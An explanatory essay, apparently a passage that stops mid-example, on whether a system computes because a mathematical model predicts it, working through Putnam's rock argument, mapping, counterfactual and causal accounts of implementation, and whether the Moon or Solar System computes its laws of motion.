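# Does a thermostat or the Moon compute? What a successful mathematical model says about the system it describes

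## What it would mean for a modelled system to compute

A physical system computes when it carries out a calculation, as a pocket calculator does when someone presses its keys. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this requires, and the disagreement extends well beyond calculators because mathematics now describes so many other systems. Astronomers calculate the Moon's position years ahead, and an engineer can describe a thermostat as a device that keeps a number, its "utility", as high as possible. Such descriptions often predict very well, which may suggest that the Moon is in some sense solving the equations that give its position.

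The inference is that if a mathematical description accurately predicts what a system does, the system performs the mathematics. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026), a paper on unconventional computing hardware, asks whether every physical system computes its own evolution, given that every one evolves by physical law. Its examples are a rock and its trajectory, and the Solar System and Newton's laws.

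People often make something close to this inference. A shopper who types 5 + 7 into a calculator, sees 12, and tries a few more sums will conclude that the calculator adds. The shopper's only evidence is that addition predicts the display. If that is enough to show that the calculator adds, a defender of the inference can ask why similar evidence isn't enough to show that the Moon computes, and an opponent has to identify what else is needed.

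### The terms

A *model* is a mathematical description that someone uses to predict or explain what a system does. If a tap runs at 10 litres a minute into an empty bath, the formula V = 10t gives the volume V in litres after t minutes, so after six minutes the bath holds 60 litres. The formula contains a multiplication, so a person who uses it has to multiply. If the inference under test is valid, the bath multiplies too.

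A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs each permitted input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 5 and 7 with 12. The function doesn't include a method for getting from input to output, and one could in principle write it as an endless table. Biologists and engineers use the word for what a part does or is for, and the two senses are easy to confuse in this subject. The second sense covers both purposes and causal roles, which Coelho Mollo distinguishes in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* using the heart and the water cycle. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, and a heart that beats at random fails at that purpose. Evaporation plays a causal role in the water cycle, but the cycle has no purpose, so if the climate alters the cycle, it works differently without failing at anything.

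An *algorithm* is a finite set of steps that turns inputs into outputs. A cooking recipe is the everyday case that Williams (2023) gives in *Implementation and Interpretation*, a dissertation on physical computation, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both) is a mathematical one. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and there are several ways to reach it:

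| Algorithm | What to do | Run on 48 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated subtraction | Take the smaller number from the larger until both are equal | 48, 18 → 30, 18 → 12, 18 → 12, 6 → 6, 6 |
| Division with remainder | Divide the larger by the smaller, keep the smaller and the remainder, and stop when the remainder is 0 | 48, 18 → 18, 12 → 12, 6 → 6, 0 |
| Trial | Try 18, 17, 16 and so on until a number divides both | 13 trials, ending at 6 |

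All three compute the same function. A function specifies only which output belongs to each input, so different procedures can compute it. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which procedure produced them, however many examples they collect. They would need to see the intermediate steps, or something that depends on those steps, such as the time taken.

Even then, competent experts might not always agree on whether two procedures are the same algorithm, as *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) suggests. The paper describes versions of Euclid's method whose runs on the same input may share only their first and last states. Two procedures might also do the same calculation but format the answer differently. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* goes further and treats the question as partly subjective, with different standards of sameness for different purposes. So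 to claim that a system runs a particular algorithm is to claim much more than that a function predicts its outputs, and the claim also depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms.

A *state* is the condition a system is in at a given moment. For most purposes a light switch has two states, on and off. The voltage on a wire can take any value in a range, so engineers group values together. This is *coarse-graining*, which means sorting many detailed physical states into a few broader ones. In an example from *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley 2023), anything between 4.5 and 5.5 volts counts as a 1 and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 volts counts as a 0.

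That rule for reading voltages is also a *mapping*, which pairs physical states with the states of an abstract machine or with the values of a function. An abstract machine is a mathematical object made up of a set of states and rules for moving between them. A mapping doesn't have to involve electronics. For example, Williams makes a pencil stroke each time her dog asks to go into the garden, and at the end of the day seven strokes map onto the number 7.

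*Implementation* is the relation a physical system must bear to an abstract computation to carry it out. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* distinguishes algorithms for addition from the cash registers that implement them. It is difficult to say what a cash register must be like physically to do this. The most permissive answer, the simple mapping account, requires only that the states the system actually passes through can be paired with the steps of the computation. Most later accounts add conditions, because such pairings are very easy to find.

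Maley argues that computer science could not have settled what it means for a physical system to compute, because the theory of computation is pure mathematics and has no physical objects in it. He compares it to number theory, which cannot establish how many clouds are in the sky. Arithmetic applies once someone has decided what counts as one cloud. Similarly, the theory of computation gives the limits on what a device can do once someone has established that the device implements a certain abstract machine.

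### Modelling a system and using one to compute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* warns that although computer programs can simulate rocks, rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems, it does not follow that these things themselves perform computations. This leaves open whether a particular river or planet computes for other reasons. On that question, the entry says only that, at first sight, few and rather special systems compute.

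Part of the confusion comes from the word "computation". Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, separates two uses of it in the sciences. In "computational astrophysics" it refers to the astronomers' tools, and no one in the field describes the heavens as computing. In "computational neuroscience" it often refers to both the tools and the brain. Shagrir's example is the introduction to a 2006 special issue of *Science*, which moves straight from computer simulations of the nervous system to the computations of single neurons. Piccinini (2007) named the two activities in his title, *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*. A computational explanation, as Maley puts it, explains what a system does by the computations it literally performs. Almost every science has a branch that runs simulations, but Maley finds this stronger kind of explanation in only a few,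 chiefly those that study brains and minds.

Modelling and computing also differ in the direction of use, as *When does a control system compute?* (2026) sets out. A scientist uses a model to work out mathematically what a physical system will do, while a person with a computer runs a physical system to find a mathematical result. The bath can be used either way. One can multiply 10 by 6 to find out how much water there will be after six minutes, or run the tap for six minutes and read the product off the side of the bath. The water's behaviour and the formula are the same in both cases.

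It is disputed whether a system computes only when someone uses it to compute. One influential definition holds that to compute is to use a physical system to find out about an abstract object, by encoding the input into the system and decoding the result. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) objects to treating that as the only conception. On its view, implementation is a fact about how the system is organised. Intervening on the system's mechanisms must make systematic differences to its later states, and it is not enough that a sequence of events can be matched to a computation afterwards. To decide whether a system computes, someone who holds the first view has to ask who encodes and decodes, while someone who holds the second has to intervene on the system and observe what changes.

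Richmond argues that even a model that accurately describes a system's inner workings need not describe a computation. He distinguishes models that only predict an outcome from *process models*, which describe how the outcome comes about. In an example he borrows from the artificial-intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, a spectator who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat does not yet understand the trick. Richmond points out that equations in calculus can correctly describe the very process by which a body moves, yet nobody concludes that the body is a "calculizer". Researchers also apply fluid dynamics to traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid.

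Richmond's radical conclusion from this is that computational explanations of the brain can work perfectly well whether or not the brain is a computer. Maley assumes instead that some things compute, others do not, and there is a fact of the matter, because he thinks computational explanation makes no sense otherwise. They disagree about what scientists need for such explanations, but on either view the falling body is a problem for the inference that a system computes because a mathematical model describes it successfully.

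### Three questions about a computing system

Williams's dissertation separates several questions that "Does it compute?" combines. The *implementation question* is under what conditions a physical system implements a computational structure, such as a particular abstract machine. The *interpretation question* is which computational process the system performs. The *individuation question* is what distinguishes computing systems from everything else.

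Williams traces some of the confusion to a sentence by the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked in 1995 what it takes for a physical system to implement "a given computation". Readers have taken the phrase to mean either an abstract structure, as Chalmers intended, or a specific task such as adding. The difference matters for an electronic device that outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. If 5 volts instead stands for 0 and 0 volts for 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which is OR, even though the device itself hasn't changed. An engineer could therefore know all the device's states and transitions, and so have a good answer to the implementation question, without knowing whether it computes AND or OR.

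The designer of a manufactured device usually decides in advance how to read its physical states as inputs and outputs. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that an engineered computer comes with a known scheme of this kind, while natural systems do not. Anyone who claims that the Moon or a plant computes has to supply a scheme and explain why it is the right one.

Philosophers commonly approach the individuation question with a list of clear cases. Piccinini, whom Shagrir quotes, requires a good theory to count calculators and digital computers as computing, and planetary systems, hurricanes and digestive systems as not computing. Shagrir stresses that the choice of cases largely determines the resulting theory. Starting with such a list is reasonable, but a theory built to exclude the Solar System cannot then serve as evidence that the Solar System does not compute.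 That evidence has to come from something one can check in the system.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some computation. Someone could agree with him about the Moon and still deny that it carries out the computation astronomers perform when they predict its orbit.

### Utility functions

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, and then predict that she will take the drink with the highest number from any menu. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work just as well, since only their order matters here. "Ana maximises utility" means that her choices always fit this pattern.

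The phrase has the same double meaning as "it solves the equation". The number 3 solves x + 4 = 7 in the sense that it satisfies the equation, while a pupil solves it by subtracting 4 from both sides. A physicist who says that the Moon's path solves the equations of motion is plainly right in the first sense. The inference under test takes this to show that the Moon also solves them in the second. "Maximises" is ambiguous in the same way. A choice can have the highest utility even if nobody compared utilities in making it. Economists often mean only this, and use utility as an *as-if description*, one that predicts behaviour without claiming that the process it mentions takes place.

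Ana might actually score each drink and pick the highest, or she might follow a rule of ordering tea if there is tea, otherwise coffee, and otherwise water. Both procedures give the same choice from every menu of those drinks, so no record of her orders could show which one she uses. Watching her read the menu might show it, because she can stop at the word "tea" if she follows the rule but has to read to the end if she scores every drink.

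## A rock warming in the sun

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests accounts of implementation on a rock that lies in the sun early in the morning. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. One can describe this as a run of a NOT gate, a simple logic device that outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. If someone feeds the gate's output back in as its next input, it alternates between 0 and 1. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the warming rock also alternates, going through the sequence 0101.

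The description is accurate, so anyone who thinks accurate description is enough for computing has to accept that the rock computed 0101 that morning, even though nobody would use it as a NOT gate.

### The simple mapping account

The view that accepts the rock is the simple mapping account, which the encyclopedia traces to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. It holds that a physical system S performs a computation C just in case:

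1. there is a mapping f from the physical states of S, or from groups of them, to the states of C; and
2. for every transition s₁ → s₂ in C, whenever S is in a physical state that f maps to s₁, S then goes into a physical state that f maps to s₂.

The phrase "or from groups of them" permits coarse-graining, and the account sets no limit on how to group the states. "Whenever" in the second condition is also weak, because it covers only the occasions that actually arise. If S never enters a state that maps to s₁, the condition holds automatically.

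### Putnam's construction

In 1988 Putnam showed how little these conditions demand. He was attacking computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. His proof concerns *finite automata*, abstract machines with a finite number of states. The simplest ones have no inputs or outputs, like the NOT gate that feeds itself. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

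1. Cut the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals.
2. For each interval, collect all the exact physical states the rock passes through, down to the last detail, and call these collections s₁ to s₇. Putnam argues that the rock is never in the same exact state twice, because signals from some natural clock in its surroundings always reach it. The collections therefore don't overlap.
3. Pick an automaton and write down the states it goes through in seven steps. Putnam picks one that gives ABABABA.
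4. Define a new physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Map a to A and b to B.

The rock now goes through abababa while the automaton goes through ABABABA. Nothing in the recipe depends on that choice of automaton. Here are the same seven minutes with labels for two others as well:

| Interval starting | Rock is in | Alternates between two states | Cycles through three states | Runs to D and stays there |
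|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A | D |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | B | D |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | C | D |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | A | D |

On the simple mapping account, all three columns are true of the rock at once. A longer run only requires dividing the time into shorter intervals. So every physical system that never repeats an exact state implements every automaton of this kind. This is a form of *unlimited pancomputationalism*, the claim that every sufficiently complex system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of them.

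Two less formal arguments support the same conclusion. Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water with so much microscopic activity that some of it might, by chance and briefly, match the steps of a human being's program. William Lycan published the example in 1981. John Searle argued that what a thing computes depends on how an observer interprets it, so under the right interpretation his wall runs Wordstar, an early word processor. Piccinini's *Does Every Physical System Compute?* updates the example to a piece of the Berlin Wall that implements Microsoft Word. Hinckfuss relies on a coincidence that nobody has shown to occur, and Chalmers finds Searle's argument much less detailed than Putnam's. Putnam's recipe is the one a theory of implementation has to block, because anyone can follow it.

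If nobody can block the argument, it causes problems beyond rocks. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, points out that the only physical fact it needs is how many states a system has. The nature of the states and the interactions between the parts don't matter, so we could decide whether a system computes without studying how it works. We would also lose ordinary computational explanations. Suppose a laptop is slow to sort a list because it uses selection sort, which takes on the order of n² steps for n items, when mergesort would take on the order of n log n. For a thousand items, that is roughly a million steps against ten thousand. If the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once, it also implements mergesort, so we can no longer cite selection sort to explain the delay.

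### Machines with inputs and outputs

A word processor takes in keystrokes and puts letters on a screen, and a wall does neither. Putnam accepted that this matters, because one cannot choose what counts as an input or an output as freely as one can group internal states. He therefore made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, which was that any system with a given input-output behavior implements every automaton with that same behavior.

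Chalmers shows why even Putnam's weaker result is hard to accept. In his example, one machine outputs 0 whatever number it is given. A second machine exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Their outputs never differ, so by Putnam's result the first machine also carries out the prime test. By the same reasoning, there would be no difference between the three procedures for finding the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, since they all give 6. Putnam concluded from his result that if having a mind is only a matter of implementing the right automaton, and any system that behaves correctly implements it, then having a mind is only a matter of behaviour.

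### Labels chosen afterwards

Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, separates standard from nonstandard ways of modelling a device as a computer, and objects that Putnam's mapping is constructed after the fact. As the encyclopedia reports his view, a genuine computational description starts with the system. Someone identifies its physical states and transitions, fixes what each state stands for, and then uses the computation to predict what the system will do next, without changing the labels. Putnam starts with the computation and divides the rock's behaviour into states that fit it, so the match comes from whoever assigns the labels.

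This rules out the table above, because nobody could list the exact states that make up *a* until the rock had gone through them or someone had calculated its behaviour in complete detail by other means. At 12:07 the rock enters a state that has no label, so the mapping gives no prediction.

Copeland's ban on later adjustments does not by itself exclude the rock with four temperatures, because an observer could fix the labels in advance. The observer could decide at dawn to write 0 for every even degree and 1 for every odd one, and then predict that the next reading after a 1 will be a 0. The prediction would come true all morning, but only because anything that changes by one degree at a time alternates between even and odd. Scheutz, in a reply to Copeland, holds that no account is tenable if it requires only a correlation between physical and abstract states.

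Engineers who hope to compute with unusual materials have a practical reason to care about the direction of the mapping, because Putnam's theorem implies that any material would work. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) starts from the system, as Copeland recommends, and looks for an algorithm that identifies the automaton a given physical system "naturally" implements.

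### What the rock would have done

The counterfactual account changes the second condition of the simple mapping account from "whenever" to "if it were". If the system were in a state that maps to s₁, it would go into a state that maps to s₂, whether or not this ever happens. The encyclopedia's rock doesn't meet this condition, because at temperature T it warms to T+1 in the morning but may cool in the evening. The rule about even and odd degrees still holds in the evening, because the labels also alternate as the rock cools. But the rule fails if cloud keeps the rock at the same temperature for an hour, because its label then stays the same, while a NOT gate with feedback would keep switching.

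*Computational Implementation* (2016) has a similar requirement: a system implements a computational model when it *reliably* conforms to the model's instructions. Chalmers finds two ways in which Putnam's rock is unreliable. First, if a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock would have gone through exact states that Putnam's recipe doesn't list. Second, the recipe covers only the states that the automaton visits on one run. For example, an automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C never reaches C if it starts in A. Putnam's recipe therefore assigns no physical state to C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to D.

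Chalmers then repairs the argument he has just criticised. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, meaning a part that steps through a sequence of states whatever the weather. Its temperature is a poor clock, but he suggests that radioactive decay might provide a better one. Suppose it also contains a *dial*, a part that can be in any of several positions and stays where someone puts it. A scratch on the surface will do. Write [3, 1] for "clock at 3, dial at 1", and assign the labels like this:

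- with the dial at 1, odd clock readings map to A and even ones to B;
- with the dial at 2, odd clock readings map to C and even ones to D.

Every conditional now holds. If the rock were in a C state, the clock would tick and put it into a D state, whether or not there was a cloud. The same construction works for any automaton without inputs, and Chalmers lets the clock run for ever to avoid the problem of what happens when it runs out. So a requirement of counterfactual support, taken alone, rules out the warming rock but not a rock with a scratch and a steady source of radiation.

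Chalmers attributes the problem to the simplicity of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a sequence of states that ends in a loop, or at most a few such sequences, and a great many things have that much structure. Inputs make the sequence branch. A clock goes through the same states whatever the input, so it cannot match a machine whose next state depends on the input.

This is of limited help, because a system might keep a record of every input it has received, so that each possible history leaves it in a different physical state. One can then label each physical state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history, and the conditionals hold again. With a record and a dial, the idle machine that always outputs 0 does implement the prime tester. Chalmers calls this result quite counterintuitive but sees no clear way to avoid it for automata of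 this type.

### Causes and separate parts

On the causal account, being in one state must cause the system to enter the next. According to the encyclopedia, the rock's being at T does not cause it to reach T+1, because the sun does the warming. Putnam tried to show that each of his states determines the next. His argument, as Chalmers quotes it, uses the rock's exact state together with the conditions at its boundary "at subsequent times", which include sunlight that has yet to arrive. Chalmers objects that this information is illegitimate. Specifying in advance everything that will strike the rock in the next minute already fixes much of what we were supposed to derive. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, also finds Putnam's notion of causation too weak.

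Whether the warming rock counts as computing depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the sun, its own states cause the warming. A defender of the causal account would then need another reason to reject the larger system, and Chalmers adds a requirement that might seem to supply one.

He replaces the simple automaton with one whose state is a list of components, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], and he calls it a *combinatorial-state automaton*. A calculator's memory, for example, has a place for each digit, and the digit in one place after the next step can depend on the digits now in several others. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and it must behave correctly for every combination of their values, including combinations that never come up.

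Searle's wall is very unlikely to implement Wordstar. It would need one patch for each character in the program's memory, and a change to one patch would have to affect the others just as a change of character affects the program. It would also be hard to fake this structure with a record of the past, because every component would have to carry the history of all the others. A system with three components would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic object implements a complex automaton of this kind by a labelling trick.

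Chalmers admits that an object of that impossible size would still count as an implementation, although he thinks it shouldn't. He also admits that the demand for separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers use *virtual memory*, which moves a stored item from place to place, so no fixed region corresponds to it. And the requirement doesn't exclude the NOT gate, which has only a single component with two values. Chalmers accepts that every system implements an automaton with one state and that most implement one with two. On his account, a rock may well perform some trivial computation, but it doesn't run a word processor.

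### Which states belong together

Chalmers doesn't object that Putnam's states are unnatural jumbles, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks physical similarity can. He proposes that detailed states grouped under one label must physically resemble one another. A digital circuit meets this requirement, since all the voltages that count as a 1 are close to one another. Putnam's state *a* doesn't, because it groups whatever the rock was doing at 12:00, 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06, and these have nothing in common that they don't also share with the minutes between. Even the encyclopedia's simple labelling fails, because it groups T with T+2 but leaves out T+1, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

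Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, ask about information instead of resemblance. Their robust mapping account, which they set out in a 2024 book, has three conditions:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto it.
2. If p₁ and p₂ map onto s₁ and s₂, then the physical transition p₁ → p₂ maps onto the computational transition s₁ → s₂.
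3. Each physical state that maps onto s gives exactly as much information about the course of the computation as s does.

The third condition, which they call *physical-computational equivalence*, excludes the rock. Suppose we know that a NOT gate is somewhere in the run 0101 and that it now shows 0. It could be at the first step or the third. But if we know that the rock is at T+2, we know it is at the third step. The temperature gives more information than the 0 it is supposed to represent. In a working gate, readings of 0.1 and 0.2 volts both mean 0, and we can't tell from either which 0 in the run we are looking at.

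The condition also rules out the rock with a clock and a dial. A clock reading of 5 maps to A, but the reading shows how many steps have passed, which A does not. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects an argument in Chalmers's style for this reason. The book calls a description *weak* if it satisfies only the conditions on states and transitions, *robust* if it also satisfies physical-computational equivalence, and *strong* if, in addition, someone can use the system to compute. The automaton built in Chalmers's style has only a weak description, while an ordinary electronic computer has a strong one.

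Anderson and Piccinini argue that the earlier repairs follow from their conditions. A mapping that meets these conditions will group similar states, respect causes and counterfactuals, and not depend on hindsight. This seems right for the rock, and theirs is the only repair here that excludes both the warming rock and the rock with a clock without a separate rule for each. It is less clear how to apply the test to something nobody designed, where we don't know beforehand which physical states are the candidates. Kersten notes that their book draws heavily on computer science and engineering and contains little about how scientists in other fields use computational models.

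### Accepting that the rock computes

Some philosophers think the search for a restriction is a mistake. In *Computation in Physical Systems: A Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) holds that computational descriptions of physical systems are interpretations we adopt for practical purposes, and that what counts as success depends on the purpose. He can still distinguish a laptop from a rock. Viewed from the top down, he says, the hardware we have designed and built computes in an obvious and practically indispensable sense.

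Curtis-Trudel grants that the rock implements every automaton but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number", we can't answer until we know what to count. The pile is fifty-two cards and also one pack, and we could get almost any number by counting other things, such as half-cards. Counting still isn't trivial, because the question of how many cards there are has one right answer. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel argues that a system implements a model only relative to a *labelling scheme*, which groups its physical states and assigns a value to each group. The rock implements different automata under different schemes, but which one it implements under a given scheme is a matter of fact.

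He adds that under a fixed scheme we can even predict that if the rock is in B now, it will be in A next. This is true of Putnam's rock, but only because whoever drew up the scheme already knew, or had worked out, which exact states would follow. Curtis-Trudel partly answers this by saying that scientists have reason to prefer schemes whose predictions hold up in new situations. But this is very close to what Copeland and the counterfactual account require, except that Curtis-Trudel applies the requirement to the choice of a scheme rather than to the definition of implementation.

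Anderson and Piccinini reply to him beneath *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, a short version of his argument. They say that even choosing what kind of thing to count does not fix the number. If a thousand statues of cats stand together in the shape of a cat, the question "how many cat statues?" has two good answers. The number is fixed by how we divide the thing into parts, and they say any such division captures something real about it. They argue that Putnam's labels capture nothing about how the rock is built or how it changes. In their book, they compare the view that everything computes everything with the view that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could carve from it.

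The two sides agree about the rock more than this exchange suggests. Curtis-Trudel thinks that no labelling scheme, including one that describes the rock as a two-state automaton, helps us understand what it does. Anderson and Piccinini think the two-state description is not even a legitimate model. Neither side would cite 0101 to explain why the rock got warm. That explanation requires the sunlight, the rock's mass and how readily it absorbs heat.

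## The Moon in its orbit

A very simple program for predicting the Moon starts from its position and velocity today and assumes that it will travel in a straight line for the next 24 hours. If we treat the orbit as a circle with a radius of 384,400 km, and take the Moon to go round once in 27.32 days, it covers about 88,000 km in a day. The program moves it that far along the tangent, the straight line that touches the circle at the Moon's present position. By Pythagoras, its new distance from the Earth is

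√(384,400² + 88,400²) ≈ 394,400 km,

which is some 10,000 km too far out. The program then uses the law of gravity to update the velocity and takes another step from the wrong place. After two days its Moon is about 20,000 km too far out.

The real Moon doesn't drift like this, because the Earth's gravity bends its path continuously and the program bends it once a day. This is good evidence that the Moon isn't running this program. It is weaker evidence against programs in general, since a programmer can shorten the step:

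| Length of step | Distance covered | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 88,400 km | 10,000 km |
| One hour | 3,700 km | 18 km |
| One minute | 61 km | 5 m |

The errors add up, so 24 one-hour steps still leave the prediction a little over 400 km off. But with short enough steps, or a better method, a program's predictions will match the Moon's positions as closely as any telescope can check. Comparing positions then can't show that the Moon isn't running the program.

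We could tell the methods for finding a greatest common divisor apart by their intermediate steps and running times, and the Moon looks nothing like the program on either count. The program needs 24 steps to predict a day's motion in hourly steps and 1,440 in one-minute steps, so a more accurate answer takes more work. The motion itself takes the Moon a day, however accurately anyone wants to know its position. The program also has to calculate the square of the distance before it can divide by it, and nobody has found anything in the sky that corresponds to this intermediate result.

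A defender of the inference can reply that the Moon computes in some other way. That depends on what we require of a computing system, and the Moon meets most of the requirements that the rock failed.

### Why the repairs let the Solar System in

On the counterfactual account, which also covers states a system never actually enters, every deterministic physical system computes some function, as Campbell and Yang (2021), in *Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?*, point out. A system is deterministic if its state at one time fixes its state at later times. Their argument for the Solar System runs as follows:

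1. The inputs are all the states the Solar System could be in at a time t₀, where a state includes the positions, velocities and masses of its bodies.
2. The outputs are the states it could be in at a later time t₁.
3. The function f takes each state at t₀ to the state at t₁ that follows by the laws of motion.
4. The mapping M pairs each physical quantity with the matching variable in those laws.
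5. If the Solar System were in any input state i, it would reach the state that M pairs with f(M(i)).

Step 5 is true because the planets would follow the laws of motion wherever they started. Campbell and Yang imagine God's hand rearranging them. Nobody can do this, but the planets still have their dispositions, just as a laptop would on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press the keys. So by the counterfactual account's standard, the Solar System computes its own laws of motion.

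The other repairs don't keep it out either:

| Requirement | The warming rock | The Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| The labels come first | Putnam groups the rock's states to fit a run he has already chosen | Astronomers choose their coordinates and then predict |
| Each state causes the next | The sun does the warming | The bodies in the system pull on one another |
| Separate parts affect one another | There is only one temperature | Each planet's motion depends on where the others are |
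| States with the same label are similar | T and T+2 go together without T+1 | Nearby positions get nearby numbers |

The equations of motion, unlike the rock's 0101, contain exactly the quantities that determine what the Solar System does next. That makes them a good model, so a test that only distinguishes good models from bad ones will count the Solar System as a computer.

Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, reached a similar result with another set of conditions. Planetary motion is a causal process that leads from initial conditions to a result, whatever meaning we give to its intermediate states. We can describe it in abstract mathematics and, at some level, as a series of discrete steps. Requiring a computer to process representations might not exclude the planets. Shagrir thinks that planets may well carry information about the Big Bang whether or not anyone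 reads it, while the symbols in a chess program stand for chess positions only because we interpret them that way. A requirement that the meaning be independent of observers could therefore admit the planets and exclude the desktop computer.

He concludes that these conditions, even together, don't separate any clear case of a computer from any clear case of something else. He therefore thinks that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. He argues that scientists take the computational perspective when they want to explain how a system performs a *semantic task*, meaning a task they specify by what the system's states represent. They do this for brains but have no reason to do it for the Moon.

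### Copeland's demand for an algorithm

Copeland holds that to compute is to execute an algorithm, a view philosophers call the *algorithm execution account*. On this view, a system must turn inputs into the right outputs and also have an *architecture*, the parts and basic operations that the algorithm relies on. Copeland takes the idea from the Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its architecture includes a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes symbols on the tape, and its algorithm is a table of instructions for the head.

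As Campbell and Yang set out the account, a thing computes a function if someone can supply a specification and a labelling scheme that fit it. The specification describes an architecture and an algorithm for the function. The labelling scheme picks out the parts of the thing that carry labels and provides a way to find each part's label at any time. The thing must also be an *honest model* of the specification, meaning that we can fix the labels beforehand and they would still give the right results for other inputs.

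Copeland considers an algorithm for the laws of motion that needs to shift the bits in a register one place to the right. A register is a row of places that each hold a 0 or a 1, and shifting an even number one place to the right halves it, so 1100 (twelve) becomes 0110 (six). He expects readers to find the idea that the Solar System consists of such registers ludicrous. He says that anyone who had another algorithm in mind must describe the Solar System's architecture and the algorithm it uses.

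Campbell and Yang take up the challenge with a much simpler machine, a *cellular automaton*, which is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all update at once at every step. In the standard version, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, but Campbell and Yang let it depend on every cell in the row. They also join the ends of the row into a loop and add one cell, marked \*, that never changes, so that the others can be told apart.

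To connect the automaton to the Earth's orbit, they lay rulers along the axes of a map of the orbit. In their simplified example, each of the two axes has three rulers made of positive and negative bars, which get shorter from one ruler to the next. A positive bar gives a 1 and a negative bar a 0, so the three rulers on an axis give the position along it as a three-digit binary number. The Earth starts at \*110000 and moves to \*011000, so they write a rule for each of the six cells that sets its next value whenever the whole row is \*110000. More rulers give more precision, and further rulers can cover velocities, masses and the other planets.

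Campbell and Yang call the resulting automaton the Solar System Simulator. Its architecture is the row of cells and how it updates, and its algorithm is the list of rules. We can fix the labels in advance, since NASA predicts the planets' motions well enough to send probes to Mars, and the rules cover any starting arrangement of the planets. Campbell and Yang conclude that the Solar System implements this automaton and is therefore a computer even on Copeland's account.

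Campbell and Yang answer two objections. The first is that nothing in the Solar System corresponds to the cell marked \*. They reply that any permanent feature will do, such as the system's having a centre of gravity, or even its "either having eight planets or not". The second is that someone could have given the same automaton rules for playing chess, while no rearrangement of the planets would make them play chess. They reply that, on Copeland's account, only the algorithm a machine actually has matters. They also argue that the line between architecture and algorithm is a matter of convention. An operator can keep a switch off by welding it, padlocking it or hanging a "do not touch" notice on it. Similarly, we can declare the rules part of the architecture, and the machine can then only simulate the Solar System.

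The first reply shows how little a label has to mean, since we can label anything by whether it has eight planets. The rules are a bigger problem. Each one applies to a single complete row, so together they form a table of every possible arrangement and the one that follows it. To follow the Moon alone to within about a kilometre, we might need 20 cells for each of two coordinates and 20 for each of two velocity components. A row of 80 cells has about 10²⁴ possible arrangements. To fill in the table, someone must first use another method to work out where the Moon goes from each of them.

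Copeland asked *how* the Solar System arrives at its answers, and a table of inputs and outputs explains little about that. But Shagrir counts look-up tables as borderline cases of computation, and nothing in Copeland's definition, as Campbell and Yang present it, rules them out. So Campbell and Yang have a good case that they meet Copeland's conditions, even though we learn almost nothing about the Solar System from their algorithm that we didn't already need to know to write it.

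### A counter made from eight sectors

The automaton also has to round because it has a finite number of cells, so it treats all the positions within one short bar as the same. Its rules can be correct only if all those positions lead to the same next row, and Campbell and Yang don't show that they do. The following example, which is not theirs, shows what can go wrong and when the rounding is harmless.

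We can divide the Moon's circular orbit into eight equal sectors of 45 degrees, numbered 0 to 7. The Moon completes an orbit in 27.32 days, so it moves about 13.2 degrees a day. If it starts at 10 degrees, in sector 0, it will be at 23.2 degrees tomorrow and still in sector 0. If it starts at 40 degrees, also in sector 0, it will be at 53.2 degrees tomorrow, in sector 1. So if we know only that the Moon is in sector 0, we can't tell which sector it will be in tomorrow.

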